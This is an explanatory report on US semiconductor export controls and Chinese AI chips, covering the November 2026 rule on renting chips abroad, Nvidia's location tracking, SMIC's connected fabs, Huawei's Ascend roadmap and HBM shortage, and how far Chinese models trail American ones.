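Export controls traditionally cover the movement of goods, and renting a chip in Malaysia does not move it across a border. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s even though no one could legally sell them to it. The US government had addressed this only in part, for example by requiring safeguards against remote access as a condition of the H200 licences it offered from January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

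The Commerce Department announced a broader rule on 16 November. It said in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Departments rarely disclaim their own rules, and this disclaimer fits with Bessent's complaint about Commerce.

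The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts rentals by restricting the supply of chips to the data centres that offer them. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later must get a licence itself. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or risk losing access to future chips. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban rentals outright.

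The limit is 12 million on the total processing performance scale that the US has used since 2023, equivalent to about 758 H100s or H800s. This makes it hard to train models that need thousands of chips at once, but a single customer with that many H800s could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. The rule adds together data centres that work as a linked system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

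Recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". A company that relied on the common understanding that renting was allowed may therefore have to defend arrangements it made before November.

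Rentals leave the US some control, which is the best argument against restricting them. American officials can try to cut off a customer's access to a data centre abroad, but they can't recall a smuggled chip from China. Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American technology also seems better suited to rentals than to sales, because the hardware stays outside China. Banning rentals could also push customers towards smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally in the months when the US was blocking the H20.

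Washington can cut off access to rented chips, but if a developer has already trained a model on them, it keeps the model. This is a good reason to limit large training runs, but a weaker reason to limit inference, because a company that rents chips to answer users' questions has to keep renting them.

On 13 November, three days before the announcement, China had warned against new controls, saying it had "consistently opposed the abuse of export control measures" (CBS News, *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips*, 2026). Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement and expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping on the trip.

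The House of Representatives has passed a separate bill that would extend export controls to remote access. If it became law, a later administration could not simply withdraw the restriction, as the Trump administration did with the Diffusion Rule. Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and would have the Commerce Department track advanced chips.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

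Nvidia announced its own tracking measures on 30 November. Cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. The board has set up a committee to oversee export controls.

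Regular location checks would have helped with Megaspeed, where the question is whether 50,000 processors are still where they should be. They would be less useful against the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, because the front company might not count as a cloud provider. Prosecutors say it lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it bought. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it, so to enforce the November rule, officials will also need to know who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers.

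## Huawei's chips and whether the controls slow Chinese AI

China can also make its own accelerators, so the US restricts the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers can import. The Biden administration tightened those limits in December 2024. In a post that month, which an aggregator site copied, Matsakis wrote that a Chinese fab (chip factory) under US sanctions had built a bridge to an unsanctioned one.

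### The bridge between two fabs

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, had described such a bridge on 28 October. It connects two fabs belonging to SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's domestically produced AI chips. One fab makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The other makes older types of chips and could import many foreign machines freely. An automated overhead track carries wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips, between the buildings.

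A chip goes through hundreds of production steps on different machines. If the listed fab can't import the machine for one step, it can send its wafers to the fab next door for that step and bring them back. The machine stays in the building SMIC bought it for. Patel and colleagues inferred that the fabs share machines this way, but they didn't document a case.

Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to the Commerce Department a week later. In his *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), he pointed out that the department could deny the listed fab a machine and approve the same machine for the neighbouring fab. His source for the bridge was SemiAnalysis, so his letter doesn't independently confirm it.

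The December rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), requires suppliers to treat two fabs as one facility if a bridge or tunnel connects them and one of them makes advanced chips. Suppliers can disregard the connection only if the Commerce Department has confirmed that the other fab's own production isn't advanced. John Moolenaar called the new provision a loophole in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024). That understates how strict the rule is, because it treats connected fabs as one by default. But the exception is weak, because a fab could truthfully show that it makes only older chips while its machines also process wafers from the advanced fab.

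Fabs can also share machines without a bridge between them. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin, an unlisted company they connect to Huawei, was building across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips. Buyers can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later. A rule that names individual sites therefore depends on officials keeping up with companies that can quickly set up new sites and new owners. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

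Its analysts suggested that officials should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. This would make bridges and shell companies much less useful, but it would also restrict machines that fabs really use for ordinary chips. Japanese and Dutch suppliers could take over some of the orders unless their governments adopted the same limits or the US extended its rules to their machines.

### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

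Huawei is responding to the limits on SMIC by connecting more chips. According to Huawei, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 the company would build large systems using the manufacturing processes available in mainland China.

Huawei's best chip that year was the Ascend 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire reported that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of these chips across 16 racks in one fast network. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in a single rack. Each Huawei chip exchanges data at about 400 GB/s, less than half the speed of a chip in Nvidia's rack, but all the chips can use their full speed at the same time. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems.

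SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's rack, for less than twice the computing power, which means each calculation takes more than twice the energy. The system draws so much because it needs many more chips for the same work and because Huawei connects the racks with optical links, which use power to turn electrical signals into light and back. Copper cables carry fast signals only a short way.

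China can meet this demand for power more easily than most countries. Patel and colleagues wrote that it could convert large substations at aluminium plants to supply data centres in less than six months. Chips are harder for China to get than electricity, and a CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's rack.

Larger systems are also harder to use well. Huawei's 8,192-chip design has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips. Chips in different pods communicate over shared connections that can become congested, so software has to keep most communication between chips that are close together.

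Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They have many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips then exchange many very small messages, and the capacity of each link matters less. But Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well its largest systems perform.

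### Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. McGuire noted that it is also less powerful than the 910C, and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips. Huawei had obtained many of the 910C's processors from TSMC through another company, in breach of US controls. Epoch AI gives a related explanation: Huawei made the 950's two pieces of silicon about 40 percent smaller than the 910C's, probably because a large piece is more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature.

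The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which, like training, needs processing power more than fast memory. The 950DT has HBM and is better at writing the answer. This lets Huawei save its HBM for the work that needs it most.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's output would be only about a third larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China through 2025.

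A shortage of HBM is the main reason Huawei can't make more chips. The US controls of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on processors, and Chinese companies kept buying large amounts of HBM. The December 2024 rules were the first to restrict exports of advanced HBM to all of China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks.

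Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's Ascend chips would contain Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other source of HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM that year as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate of smuggled HBM, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors. Comparing processing power also understates how Huawei compares with Nvidia for some kinds of inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would equal 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. But Huawei's output in 2026 would have to be about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate to equal Nvidia's, and no plausible error is that large.

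According to a separate CFR analysis, a million H200s would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. Since an H200 has the same processor as an H100, this implies a domestic supply of about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. China's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's under either estimate.

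### Huawei's announcements in September 2026

Epoch AI made its estimates before Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, where the company brought some of its plans forward. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule.

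Huawei also said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C. If each has 384 chips, those systems contain at least 384,000, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

The new Ascend 960 system links 4,096 chips and can perform up to 8 million trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is about 2,000 trillion per chip, almost exactly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will reach that speed in early 2027.

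The system converts electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of each chip. Huawei said this saves more than 550 kilowatts compared with conventional optical parts, or about 134 watts a chip.

In 2025, however, Huawei had planned a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s, almost four times as many. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, described the 4,096 chips as an increase from 1,024 in the previous generation, although Huawei had announced 8,192 for that generation. A pod in the older design has 1,024 chips, so Huawei may now be counting each pod as a system. It may also have scaled back its plans.

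An earlier launch does little to ease the shortage of HBM. The 960 system has a million gigabytes of it and performs about 8 trillion operations a second for each gigabyte. The 950DT performs about 7 trillion with its full memory and about 10 trillion in a version with less memory. Huawei would therefore get roughly the same total computing power from a given supply of HBM, but in fewer, more powerful chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company admitted at the conference that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

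Even so, Huawei scheduled a cloud service using Ascend 950 systems to launch in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Trump administration officials want to keep Huawei from supplying other countries. A shortage limits how much Huawei can offer them but does not stop it from looking for customers there.

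### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described the controls the US introduced that year as a bet. The US chose to damage China's abilities immediately instead of continuing to sell to it and preserving American influence for later. It expected that China would then be unable to catch up, however hard it tried. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* also described the December 2024 rules as a gamble. Those rules targeted Huawei and SMIC, the two companies most central to Beijing's effort to do without foreign chips.

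Nvidia has often objected publicly that the controls hurt American business. In January 2025 its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said the Biden administration's last set of chip rules would weaken "America's global competitiveness", GZERO Media reported. Lost sales could hurt American companies whether or not China's own chips improved.

The evidence that China is becoming more self-reliant comes largely from progress by Chinese makers of chipmaking machines. American Affairs, a policy journal, expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to use Chinese machines for half of its equipment, which it says was inconceivable in 2022. Some of the remaining machines are much harder to replace. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several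 passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more.

The controls have also influenced the methods Huawei is developing. It plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, because SMIC can't make the circuits much smaller. US rules don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

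Huawei is stacking small phone chips first. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of them work, only 12 percent of chips at the largest size used for AI would. A stack needs two working layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1 percent of the large ones. Huawei doesn't plan to stack Ascend chips until 2030, and Nvidia expects to have stacked chips in 2028.

None of this proves that the controls caused China's investment. Patel and colleagues argue that subsidies and pressure to buy Chinese would have taken business from foreign makers of simpler machines even without the controls. They add that selling foreign machines to China can help it replace them, because Chinese fabs install a domestic machine next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both and use the results to improve the domestic one. If so, selling freely would also speed up China's self-reliance,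 at least in equipment.

McGuire was confident that China needed American chips too badly to refuse them for long. He wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. Washington then approved H200 exports, but Beijing still kept most of the chips out of the mainland. It may be holding out for Nvidia's newer chips or protecting its own suppliers.

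Both sides can be partly right, because one describes how much computing power China has and the other describes how fast its industry is improving. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from about 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

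### What DeepSeek's success can prove

People who think the controls made Chinese companies more efficient often cite DeepSeek. It trained V3 on fewer chips than many people thought a leading model needed, using methods suited to the H800's slow connections between chips. A company with unlimited H100s would have had less reason to develop some of those methods.

But V3 is a poor test of what strict controls do, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell to China and that were as fast at calculating as the H100. Efficient methods also don't remove the need for chips, since a company with efficient methods can use more chips to train a better model or run more experiments. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, so American companies can use them too.

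According to McGuire, DeepSeek has said repeatedly that computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. The company has little to gain from telling customers this, though it might say so partly to explain weaker results.

DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's chips is more direct evidence. The company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI recounts that they still couldn't complete a training run and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek lost time, and it could recover only because it still had Nvidia chips.

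The failure may also have helped Huawei. When a customer puts heavy demands on the chips, Huawei's engineers can find and fix faults in CANN, its programming tools. Nvidia improved CUDA in the same way. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could do this for Huawei, and that a shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to try. But it says CANN is still years behind and Chinese companies choose Nvidia when they can. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report on the September conference, likewise cites analysts who say training in China still often relies on American chips.

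### Three months behind

Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores on 3 December and estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

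The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in three months, yet Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If the controls worked only by limiting the chips China makes, and if models depended only on chips, the gap between American and Chinese models should be far longer than three months.

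Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented, as well as Huawei's. A single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, so China can keep up on its best models if it concentrates what it has. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that China had enough chips for the world's largest training system, although its largest known systems were then a third the size of the largest American ones. Developers who are behind can also learn from published methods and avoid some of the leaders' failed experiments.

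A small gap could therefore mean that the controls did very little or that they prevented China from taking the lead. Determining which is true would require knowing how good Kimi would be if Moonshot had been free to buy any chip since 2022. The gap also isn't a reliable measure of access to chips. By Raschka's calculation, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed models, though no export control stops Amazon from buying Nvidia's best chips.

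Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a model's developer can serve. A shortage of chips may cause slower services, higher prices or limits on use before it lowers benchmark scores. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributed most of the difference to China's lack of chips.
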